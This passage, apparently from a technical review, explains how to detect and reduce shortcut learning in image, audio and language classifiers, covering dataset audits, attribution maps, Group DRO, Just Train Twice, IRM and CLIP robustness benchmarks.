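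The opposite edit removes the core feature and keeps the rest. Examples include covering the lungs in chest X-rays, as Sourget and colleagues did, and deleting the premise from a language test or the image from a visual question. If a classifier trained only on the remainder beats chance, the dataset contains a shortcut. If an already trained model beats chance on the remainder, that model can use the shortcut. Neither result shows that a model uses the shortcut when the core feature is present, so developers also need to edit inputs that still contain that feature.

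### Screening a dataset for candidates

G-AUDIT, a method for auditing datasets by Drenkow and colleagues, ranks recorded attributes, such as each patient's age or the height of each image, by two measures before anyone trains a diagnostic model. Users don't have to suspect a particular attribute in advance, but the method can only rank attributes that were recorded.

The first measure, utility, is how much knowing an attribute $A$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

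$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. In the earlier example of two skin clinics, the uncertainty about whether a lesion is malignant is 0.91 bits. Knowing the clinic removes 0.28 bits of it, and knowing whether the picture has a ruler removes 0.09. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the figure for chance and for the number of categories.

The second measure, detectability, is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute and compare its predictions with the true values on images it hasn't trained on. But a network might guess a patient's age by recognising cancer, which is more common in older people, so where the disease affects the image, the researchers train separate predictors for malignant and benign cases.

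Skin colour in the ISIC 2019 data shows why the ranking needs both detectability and utility. In the preprint, skin colour had a detectability of 0.424, far above that of the patient's age, but a utility of 0.000, so by itself it did not help a model with the diagnosis.

The highest utilities, for the year of collection and the size of the image, were about 0.05. With two equally common labels, a two-valued feature with that utility matches the label about 63% of the time. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark of varying utility to the images, trained models on them, and then reversed the mark in the test images so that it always matched the wrong label. When the mark's utility was similar to that of the top attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and was reversed in every test image.

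A predecessor of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), checked this kind of screening against hundreds of trained models and reported that it reliably found nearly imperceptible artefacts. Drenkow and colleagues say that their audit would automatically have detected the hospital watermarks and chest drains that other researchers found by hand, but it could do so only if someone had recorded which images contain them. The attributes they audited for ISIC 2019 did not include rulers or the coloured patches that Le and colleagues studied.

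A real sign of the disease would also score well on both measures and rank high, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which attributes shouldn't matter.

### A feature can be present without being used

Other methods test whether a trained network encodes an attribute, such as a patient's sex. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the network's internal signals. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the attribute, but its output may not depend on it.

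Suppose the last layer of a network receives two signals, $l$ for the look of the lesion and $r$ for the ruler, where $r$ is +1 if there is a ruler and −1 if there isn't. One network computes its cancer score as $2l + 0r$ and another as $2l + 0.5r$. In both networks, a probe can detect the ruler from the signals with 100% accuracy. Adding a ruler to the image doesn't change the first network's score but raises the second's by 1. This edit distinguishes the two networks, but the probe can't, because it uses only the signals and not the weights that come after them.

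Real networks can resemble the first one, as the photoacoustic networks of Bender and colleagues did when the machine and the disease were uncorrelated in the training data.

Combining many such tests makes false alarms rarer but doesn't remove this limitation. When Cajas and colleagues required at least seven of 12 detectors to agree, the false alarms on artificial data disappeared. But only five detectors found a weak planted difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so the rule would have missed it. Agreement among detectors is better evidence that a network encodes an attribute, but it doesn't show whether the diagnosis depends on that attribute.

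### The horse and the watermark

When developers have neither a suspected feature nor a list of features to test, they can ask which parts of an input contributed to the model's answer. An attribution map scores each pixel by its contribution and displays the scores as a heat map.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score for one answer, such as "horse", and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

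$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

If a unit's share is 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 0.6 and 0.3. At the end, the pixels' shares add up to the original score.

Two classifiers both recognised horses very accurately in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The maps for one, a neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider, while those for the other, which used an older technique called Fisher vectors, highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright watermark there, and nobody had noticed that it went with horses.

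Editing the pictures confirmed what the maps suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but left the network's almost unchanged. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

People can't study thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them:

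1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps together by spectral clustering, a standard method for finding clusters.
4. Pick out the clearly separated clusters and show them to a person.

For the older classifier, SpRAy found four ways of recognising a horse: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the software had filled in the borders. Around aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand.

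### Models trained without labels

A model that learns without labels produces a list of numbers for each image, not a score for a class such as "horse" that can be traced back to parts of the image. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore used BiLRP, which traces the similarity between two images' lists back to pairs of regions, one in each image.

They applied it to PubMedCLIP, the pretrained medical model that their COVID-19 classifier was built on. In two example pairs of X-rays from infected people, the similarity came from text-like marks on both images. The same kind of analysis showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched them by the truck. For pictures of fish, all three models responded to the people in the pictures.

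These maps cover only a few examples, but accuracy tests support them. Putting the logo on every truck picture lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier from 85.0% to 80.5%. When the researchers kept only fish pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. These losses are modest, so most of the classifiers' answers didn't depend on logos or people. But developers build many systems on the same pretrained model, and each can inherit its shortcuts.

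Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. Text in a picture often helps CLIP match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and they can do this using only a person in the middle.

In one example from factory inspection, a simple detector compared each new product with pictures of good ones. Maps of what influenced its decisions showed that it relied partly on irrelevant fine detail in the background. When a better method of resizing the images smoothed that detail away, the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

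### When the user doesn't know what to look for

The horse example suggests that attribution maps are well suited to finding unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with models they had deliberately trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

Maps could confirm that a model relied on a visible feature, such as the tag, if the user already suspected the feature and looked at images containing it. They were less effective for the blur. This is unsurprising, because a map shows where a network found something but not what it found. To imitate a user with no suspicion, the researchers compared maps of ordinary images, without the planted feature, from models that did and didn't rely on it. These maps couldn't conclusively reveal the reliance. Maps also falsely highlighted the feature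 for models that didn't use it.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. None of the three kinds of explanation tested effectively helped participants who hadn't been warned about possible spurious features. Among those who had been warned, only one kind helped, and only when the spurious feature was visible. That kind measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user defines in advance, so it can't find a feature the user hasn't thought of.

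The conflict with the horse example comes partly from which images people inspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't suspect the tag either, but a fifth of the horse pictures had it, so ten random maps would include at least one tagged picture 89% of the time. For a feature in 1% of the pictures, the chance would be about 10%. Clustering the maps of a whole dataset helps find rare features, but it doesn't reduce the blur or the false alarms.

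Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations of a model's decisions often contain evidence of a spurious correlation but that people can't see it. They trained 100 models with a planted artefact and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from the explanations which kind of model produced them. When the artefact was a small square in the corner of pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time from heat maps and 89% from lists of influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

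However, the classifier had learned from the explanations of 140 models, each labeled by whether it relied on that square. A developer would already have to know about the square to build such a training set. The result shows that better tools are possible, but it doesn't provide one for finding unknown features.

### Putting explanations into words

In a September 2026 study, *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes silence parts of a recording to find out which moments a sound classifier's answer depends on. They keep the most important 10%, and six audio-language models describe the sounds in it. A language model then looks for concepts that recur across 30 recordings of a class, and the method reports those that at least three of the six models agree on.

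The researchers trained five classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another sound. They tested each classifier on recordings with and without the second sound. The scores in the table average the accuracy on the target sound and on all other sounds.

| Target and accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
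| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so each had learned its shortcut. The method identified three of these shortcuts clearly but described the wind only as "continuous sound". The dog classifier hadn't learned to use the clock, and the method correctly didn't report it.

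This improves on asking people to interpret maps, but the researchers knew which words to look for. A developer who didn't might well overlook "continuous sound" next to "bird chirping". The method also reported "explosion" and "beep" for an applause classifier trained without laughter. The researchers think the audio-language models mistook dense applause for an explosion and cut-off music for a beep.

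Another concept for that classifier was "crowd noise", which the researchers count as a possible shortcut they hadn't planted. Labels on 21 of the 30 recordings mention a crowd, but a crowd can be audible during the important moments without affecting the answer. One could test whether crowd noise affects the answer by adding it to recordings without applause and counting how many the classifier then labels "applause".

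## How can the reliance be reduced, and how well do the methods work?

Developers who find that a bird classifier relies on backgrounds can change how much each training image counts, the quantity that training minimises, or the images themselves. Their options depend mostly on what they know about the data. Some methods require a group label for every training image, others require only a record of where each image came from, and a few reportedly need neither.

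### When every example has a group label

The simplest remedy is to rebalance the training data. If training on Waterbirds draws equally often from all four groups, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 21 times as often as before, and the background no longer predicts the label. Keeping only 56 images from each group also removes the correlation, but it discards 95% of the data.

Rebalancing sets the weights by group size, which is only a rough guide to how hard a group is to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) sets them by how badly the network is doing. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss on group $g$, it looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise the largest of these losses:

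$$\min_\theta \, \max_g \, L_g(\theta).$$

Training only on the worst group at each step can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight $q_g$ and adjust it gradually. Each update multiplies a group's weight by the exponential of its loss, then divides by the total so that the weights still add up to 1:

$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}},$$

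where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose four groups start with equal weights of 0.25 and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5. With a step size of 1, the first two weights grow by a factor of 1.11 and the last two by 4.48. After division by the total, the weights are about 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40. If the losses stayed the same, another update would give 0.03, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.47. Between updates, the network takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss, so it works hardest on the groups it handles worst. This adds less than 5% to the running time, and the finished network doesn't need group labels for new images.

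Group DRO does little for a network that can memorise its training data. Once the network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero even on the worst group, so Group DRO has little left to minimise. With ordinary settings on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, Group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as standard training.

Sagawa and colleagues got much better results by preventing memorisation, either by stopping training early or by penalising large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual. With the penalty, Group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 86.7% in CelebA. The same penalty made standard training worse, with scores of only 21.3% and 37.8%. A network that can't memorise the exceptions has to get some training examples wrong, and under standard training those errors fall mainly on the smallest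 groups.

For small groups, the model was still less accurate on new images than on training images. To compensate, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,600, so training gives the small group more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

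Rebalancing came close to Group DRO on images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, where negation words were the spurious feature, rebalancing scored 64.8%, below both Group DRO (77.7%) and standard training (66.4%), apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues also show that for losses shaped like those of neural networks, there may be no fixed set of group weights that leads to the Group DRO solution.

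*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that focusing on the worst group is risky if its labels are unreliable. If a fifth of a group's labels are wrong at random, no model can get its average log loss on that group below 0.50 without memorising the mistakes. The other groups' losses can fall well below that, so training keeps giving the mislabelled group more weight, which pushes the network to memorise the wrong labels.

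### When nobody recorded the groups

Balancing the labels is a simple first step because it requires no information about backgrounds. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites evidence that this alone can improve results for the worst group. Balancing doesn't remove the correlation, since 95% of the waterbirds are still on water, but it corrects the network's tendency to predict "landbird" when its confidence is low.

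Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, try to find the minority examples from a network's mistakes:

1. Train a first network in the standard way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the data, with the collected examples repeated many times.

The method assumes that the first network learns the spurious feature early and therefore makes most of its mistakes where that feature misleads. This was roughly true on Waterbirds, where the first network misclassified about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of its mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

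The other 81% of the mistakes came from other groups, and some of those were useful too. Leaving out the misclassified waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because waterbirds of any kind are scarce in the data. Replacing each collected image with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, much like rebalancing, rather than by finding especially informative images.

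The table shows Liu and colleagues' results. CVaR DRO repeatedly focuses training on the fraction of examples that currently has the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side and deliberately biases the first towards easy examples.

| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
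| Standard training | No | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 96.0% | 75.9% | 82.5% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Just Train Twice recovers most of the benefit of Group DRO on both datasets. But its assumption fails if the first network trains so long that it makes no mistakes on the training data, like the ResNet50 that classified every Waterbirds training image correctly after 300 passes. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse outside that range.

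Using training mistakes to find examples with a spurious feature can also fail when the feature is uncommon. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) trained networks to tell men from women in photographs where 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The networks misclassified many women with glasses, but their mistakes on the training data didn't show which photographs contained glasses, even when half of the men wore them. The training data also had no women with glasses, so rebalancing and Just Train Twice would have had no such examples to repeat.

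### When the data come from several places

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper that gave the cows and camels example, uses a record of where each example came from. It treats each source as an environment and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

Suppose the colour of the ground correctly predicts the animal in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, while a shape detector is right 85% of the time in both. With equally many pictures from each country, colour is also right 85% of the time overall, so standard training would not favour shape. But a classifier that uses shape should be 85% confident in both countries, while one that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first and 90% confident in the second, so no single confidence level is best for both.

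The practical version of IRM adds a penalty for each environment $e$:

$$\sum_e \left[\,L_e + \lambda \left(\frac{\partial L_e}{\partial w}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $w$ multiplies all the classifier's scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is measured at $w = 1$. A nonzero slope means the classifier would do better in that environment if it were more or less confident. For a colour classifier with 85% confidence, the slopes of the logistic loss are 0.09 in the first country and −0.09 in the second, while for the shape classifier both are zero.

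This works only if the spurious correlation differs between environments, which it doesn't when cows stand on grass in every country, as noted earlier. There also have to be enough environments, because with too few, a classifier can pass the test by combining spurious cues. Suppose the pictures carry a photographer's mark that matches the animal 90% of the time in the first country and 80% in the second, while the colour matches it 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. If the two cues err independently, a classifier that counts them equally is right in both countries 97% of the time when they agree and no more than 50% of the time when they disagree.

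The core feature can also fail the test. If one country's labels contain more mistakes, shape predicts them less well there, and the penalty discourages the network from using shape. Memorisation also makes IRM ineffective, much as it does Group DRO, because once a network fits every training example with high confidence, the losses and slopes are all close to zero, whatever features it uses.

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods for learning from several environments and found that well-tuned standard training often matched them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite this among several benchmark studies with mixed results. They add that papers proposing a method usually compare it with only a few others, on datasets the proposers chose. The 2020 result is a good reason to doubt small improvements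 over a carelessly tuned baseline. It doesn't show that standard training is robust, since two methods can also perform equally well because they fail on the same images. The gains of 14 to 42 points in the table above for Just Train Twice and Group DRO are too large to dismiss as the result of poor tuning.

### Changing the examples

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples that keep the label but change an irrelevant feature. *Invisible Shortcuts* lists stylisation and mixup as two common forms. Geirhos and colleagues used stylisation to make texture uninformative, while mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Augmentation works best when developers know what to alter. Pasting every bird onto a random background breaks the link between water and waterbirds, but flipping the pictures or changing their brightness leaves it intact.

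In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a generative model edits each image just enough to change the trained network's answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If the edit turned a frown into a smile, the correct answer has changed, and the method discards the edited image. If the edit only darkened a watermark, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. The added images tend to fall into the minority groups, so the method can supply examples of these groups even when the original data have none.

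Developers can also remove training examples. Mulchandani and Kim found that a small number of them can cause most of the reliance on a spurious feature. They drew a line through 100 images of one class in CIFAR-10. The network hardly used the line when these were the images whose objects were easiest to recognise. When they were the hardest, the network often misclassified images of another class as the first class if they contained the line. This is because the loss on easy images soon becomes small, so learning the line reduces it much less than it does on hard images.

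Their method removes a small part of the training data chosen to include these influential examples. By the researchers' own assessment, reported by their university (NC State, 2025), this has no significant adverse effects and works better than earlier methods, even on datasets where those methods can identify the spurious feature. *Better than Balancing* proposes a similar method, but finds the examples by estimating how much each one contributes to the reliance.

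Pruning removes hard examples that teach the network a spurious correlation, such as hard pictures of men with glasses, whereas Just Train Twice repeats hard examples that teach it not to use one, such as waterbirds on land. Both kinds can have a high loss, so on Waterbirds a rule that deleted the hardest images could delete many of the 56 waterbirds on land, which matter most. To avoid this, developers would have to look for hard images only where the background matches the bird. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, note that choosing a subset that represents the minority better may require group labels, which developers usually don't have.

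The examples also have to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two ways of deleting examples from a network that had already learned from them. One was to continue training without those examples for as long as the original training. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the spurious pattern about as much as before.

### A test with eight minority images

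Many of these results come from datasets with dozens or hundreds of minority examples, and with validation data that cover every group well. In their April 2026 comparison, Delzer and Bender tested a harder case, using five image datasets, four of them in two versions, for a total of nine tests. Eight of the tests had 1,000 images for training and validation, with eight training images and two validation images from each minority group. The images ranged from artificial squares to tissue slides, where the spurious feature was the colour cast of the hospital's images.

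Every method started from the same network, a ResNet-18 trained in the standard way. All the methods except CFKD received correct group labels. Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first find a direction in the network's internal signals that represents the spurious feature. P-ClArC then removes that direction, much as Fein and colleagues did for length in reward models, while RR-ClArC trains the network to be less sensitive to it. The table shows each method's average results over the nine tests.

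| Method | All groups weighted equally | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

With groups weighted equally, CFKD had the highest accuracy in six of the nine tests. But its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which none of the other methods could use. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images per test, because CFKD made four from each original. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the comparison isn't fully independent. In one version of the hospital test, CFKD left the equally weighted accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

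The test conditions unusually disadvantaged last-layer retraining, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the layer on images the network had already seen. Most tests used only 32 of these images, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so it had little left to learn from them. Retraining on pictures of ovarian follicles, with 93 images per group, raised the equally weighted accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, only about a point below CFKD. Group DRO may also have been at a disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from the start instead of repairing a biased one.

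Delzer and Bender then tried replacing the known group labels with labels from SpRAy, the method that sorts attribution maps into clusters. In four of the nine tests, they couldn't get usable labels even after extensive tuning. In one attempt, SpRAy grouped the tissue slides by a black bar across a few images instead of by hospital. Correcting a network with poor group labels can also make it perform worse than no correction. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected network and 79.8% for RR-ClArC with correct labels.

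*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) got its best results by combining methods. In one test, a digit task, writing style was the shortcut, and the test data reversed the link between digit and style. Rebalancing combined with a technique for separating digit from style in the network's signals improved the AUC by about 10% over standard training. One other method did about as well, and the rest gained between 3% and 9%.

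### Tuning can bring the group labels back

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings. Just Train Twice requires developers to choose when to stop training the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified when training the second. Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. The table shows the worst-group accuracy on test images when they tuned for average accuracy instead.

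| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without the labels, all three methods scored below standard training's 72.6% and 47.2%, though Liu and colleagues had also tuned standard training for the worst group. So most of the apparent gain from these methods depends on knowing the spurious feature beforehand. Margin control, however, kept most of its smaller gains when Puli and colleagues tuned it without group labels.

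The number of labelled images can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 validation images, but only 76.0% with half as many. Delzer and Bender had just two validation images in each minority group for most of their tests, so measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They consider tuning unreliable under these conditions, and some methods did score higher with SpRAy's imperfect labels than with the correct ones.

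### Removing one spurious feature can strengthen another

Most of these experiments have one known spurious feature, but real data often have several. According to *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others.

Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of pictures, a watermark matches it in 90%, and the network's estimate from the animal's shape is right in 80%, with independent errors. The best classifier weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives 2.94 for the background, 2.20 for the watermark and 1.39 for the shape. When the watermark is wrong, the classifier is right only if the background and the shape are both right, which happens in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of those pictures. If developers then balance the data by background, the background's weight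 drops to zero. The watermark now always outweighs the shape, so accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark falls to 0%.

A test that measured only the four groups defined by label and background would miss this substitution, because accuracy in each group would be 90%, the rate at which the watermark matches the label. Lamparth and colleagues suspected a similar substitution in language models when a length penalty made answers more confident.

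Group labels for every known feature would help, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of features. Two classes and five two-valued features make 64 groups, many of which may be empty. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le et al., 2025) reports a method that needs no group labels and can reduce several spurious correlations at once. The method searches a trained network for a subnetwork that uses only the core features. Delzer and Bender considered only one spurious feature at a time, so their ranking can't show which methods avoid substituting one spurious feature for another.

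### The cost in average accuracy

As with last-layer retraining, gains for the worst group often come with lower average accuracy. On CelebA, Just Train Twice lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%, which means 76 more errors per 1,000 photographs. Blond men, the worst group under standard training, make up about nine of those 1,000. Raising accuracy on them from 47% to at least 81% prevents three or four errors, so the model makes about 80 more errors on the other groups.

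Group DRO added 27 errors per 1,000 photographs overall and raised the worst group's accuracy to 88.9%, a better balance than Just Train Twice achieved. Some of the accuracy lost with Just Train Twice therefore comes from not knowing the groups, and better group labels could reduce that loss.

Whether either trade is worth making depends on where people will use the network and which errors matter most. If new photographs resemble the old ones and every error matters equally, standard training is the better choice for CelebA. It is harder to defend if the errors affect the same people each time, or if the correlation may weaken after training. If blond men made up a quarter of the new photographs, the same improvement on them would prevent at least 85 errors per 1,000 photographs.

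## Do larger models and more data solve the problem, or is it a limit of learning from correlations?

Rebalancing, pruning and editing each repair a particular dataset. If a large model trained on varied data learned few shortcuts, developers would have less to repair.

Some results support this hope. CLIP and similar models, which learn by matching images to captions, can classify photographs without any training on the task. A developer writes captions for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and the model picks the answer whose captions fit best. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 such models this way. On the celebrity photographs, the best one scored 89.2% on its worst group. Standard training usually achieves about half that, and Group DRO reached 88.9% with a group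 label for every training image. The CLIP-style models had never trained on the skewed celebrity photographs, so they had less opportunity to learn that blonds are usually women.

However, web images have their own correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers dropped by 69.1% when there was no baby in the picture. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. A differently designed model trained on 12 million pairs depended less on the background.

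### Animals in unusual surroundings

Many tests on which CLIP had looked robust were designed around the mistakes of networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned from other data, so it could pass these tests and still have shortcuts of its own. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, therefore built a test called CounterAnimal from CLIP's mistakes:

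1. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
2. They removed unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand.
3. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds.
4. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

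The finished set covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees. Every other CLIP model tested also did worse on the hard photographs.

Networks trained only on ImageNet often lost less accuracy than CLIP models between the easy and hard groups. One of them, a transformer called ViT-B/16, lost 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture lost 14 to 21. This doesn't show that ImageNet training is more robust in general, because the test was built from CLIP models' mistakes, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Earlier tests put ImageNet networks at a disadvantage in the same way.

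Backgrounds also explain only part of the gap. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut the animals out and placed them on plain grey. This narrowed the gap for one CLIP model from 15.0 to 8.5 points but didn't close it. The hard photographs may be harder for other reasons. For example, a vulture in a tree could be partly hidden by branches.

### Bigger models or more data?

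Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on the hard photographs. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, the drop in accuracy shrank from 20.0 points for a small model to 10.6 for the largest. More data of the same kind made little difference. Increasing the training data from 400 million pairs to two billion reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points for one architecture and from 17.6 to 16.0 for another.

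Two years later, Sarridis and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In one of their tests, UrbanCars, a model has to tell city cars from country cars. The images have two spurious features, the background and an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows how closely the models' ranking by size or by amount of training data matched their ranking on each test, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

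| | ImageNet, accuracy | Celebrity hair colour, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

They also compared models that differed only in size. Larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average on the worst group in UrbanCars, but the larger model scored higher in 12 of the comparisons and the smaller one in 13. The results for four model sizes trained on LAION-2B show how erratic this measure is.

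| Model, from smallest to largest | CounterAnimal, accuracy lost | Celebrity hair colour, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 16.0 points | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| H | 12.6 points | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| g | 13.5 points | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| bigG | 10.6 points | 87.6% | 78.4% |

The largest model is the best on all three tests. In another family, SigLIP2, the UrbanCars score went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the models grew. Such swings may have little to do with backgrounds, because a model with a slight bias towards answering "city car" will do badly on some group of country cars even if the background doesn't affect its answers. With a different set of captions, the figure of 0.05 for model size rose to 0.19, which is statistically significant for 194 models. It is therefore safer to conclude that larger models don't reliably solve the problem than that they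 make it worse.

The studies' results on data differ less than their conclusions do. The collections in the 2026 study range from 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs, and models trained on the smallest ones did very poorly, which could explain much of the apparent benefit of more data. Increasing the LAION data from 400 million pairs to two billion raised the average UrbanCars score only from 60.3% to 62.2%, which is consistent with the small effect on CounterAnimal.

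Both studies recommend better-filtered data. On CounterAnimal, models of size L lost about 10 points when trained on filtered collections and 16.0 when trained on LAION-2B. Sarridis and colleagues report a 25-point gap on UrbanCars between a curated and an unfiltered collection of similar size and attribute it to "curation alone". This claim is too strong because the two averages they compare come from different sets of models. In the same comparison, the average was 62.0% for both a filtered and an unfiltered collection of about a billion pairs.

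### Why the new data has to break the correlation

Suppose a collection has a million photographs of polar bears and brown bears, and the background, snow or forest, indicates the right species in 95% of them. Adding nine million photographs from the same sources leaves that figure at 95%. If the network's shape detector is right 90% of the time, the network still does best by following the background.

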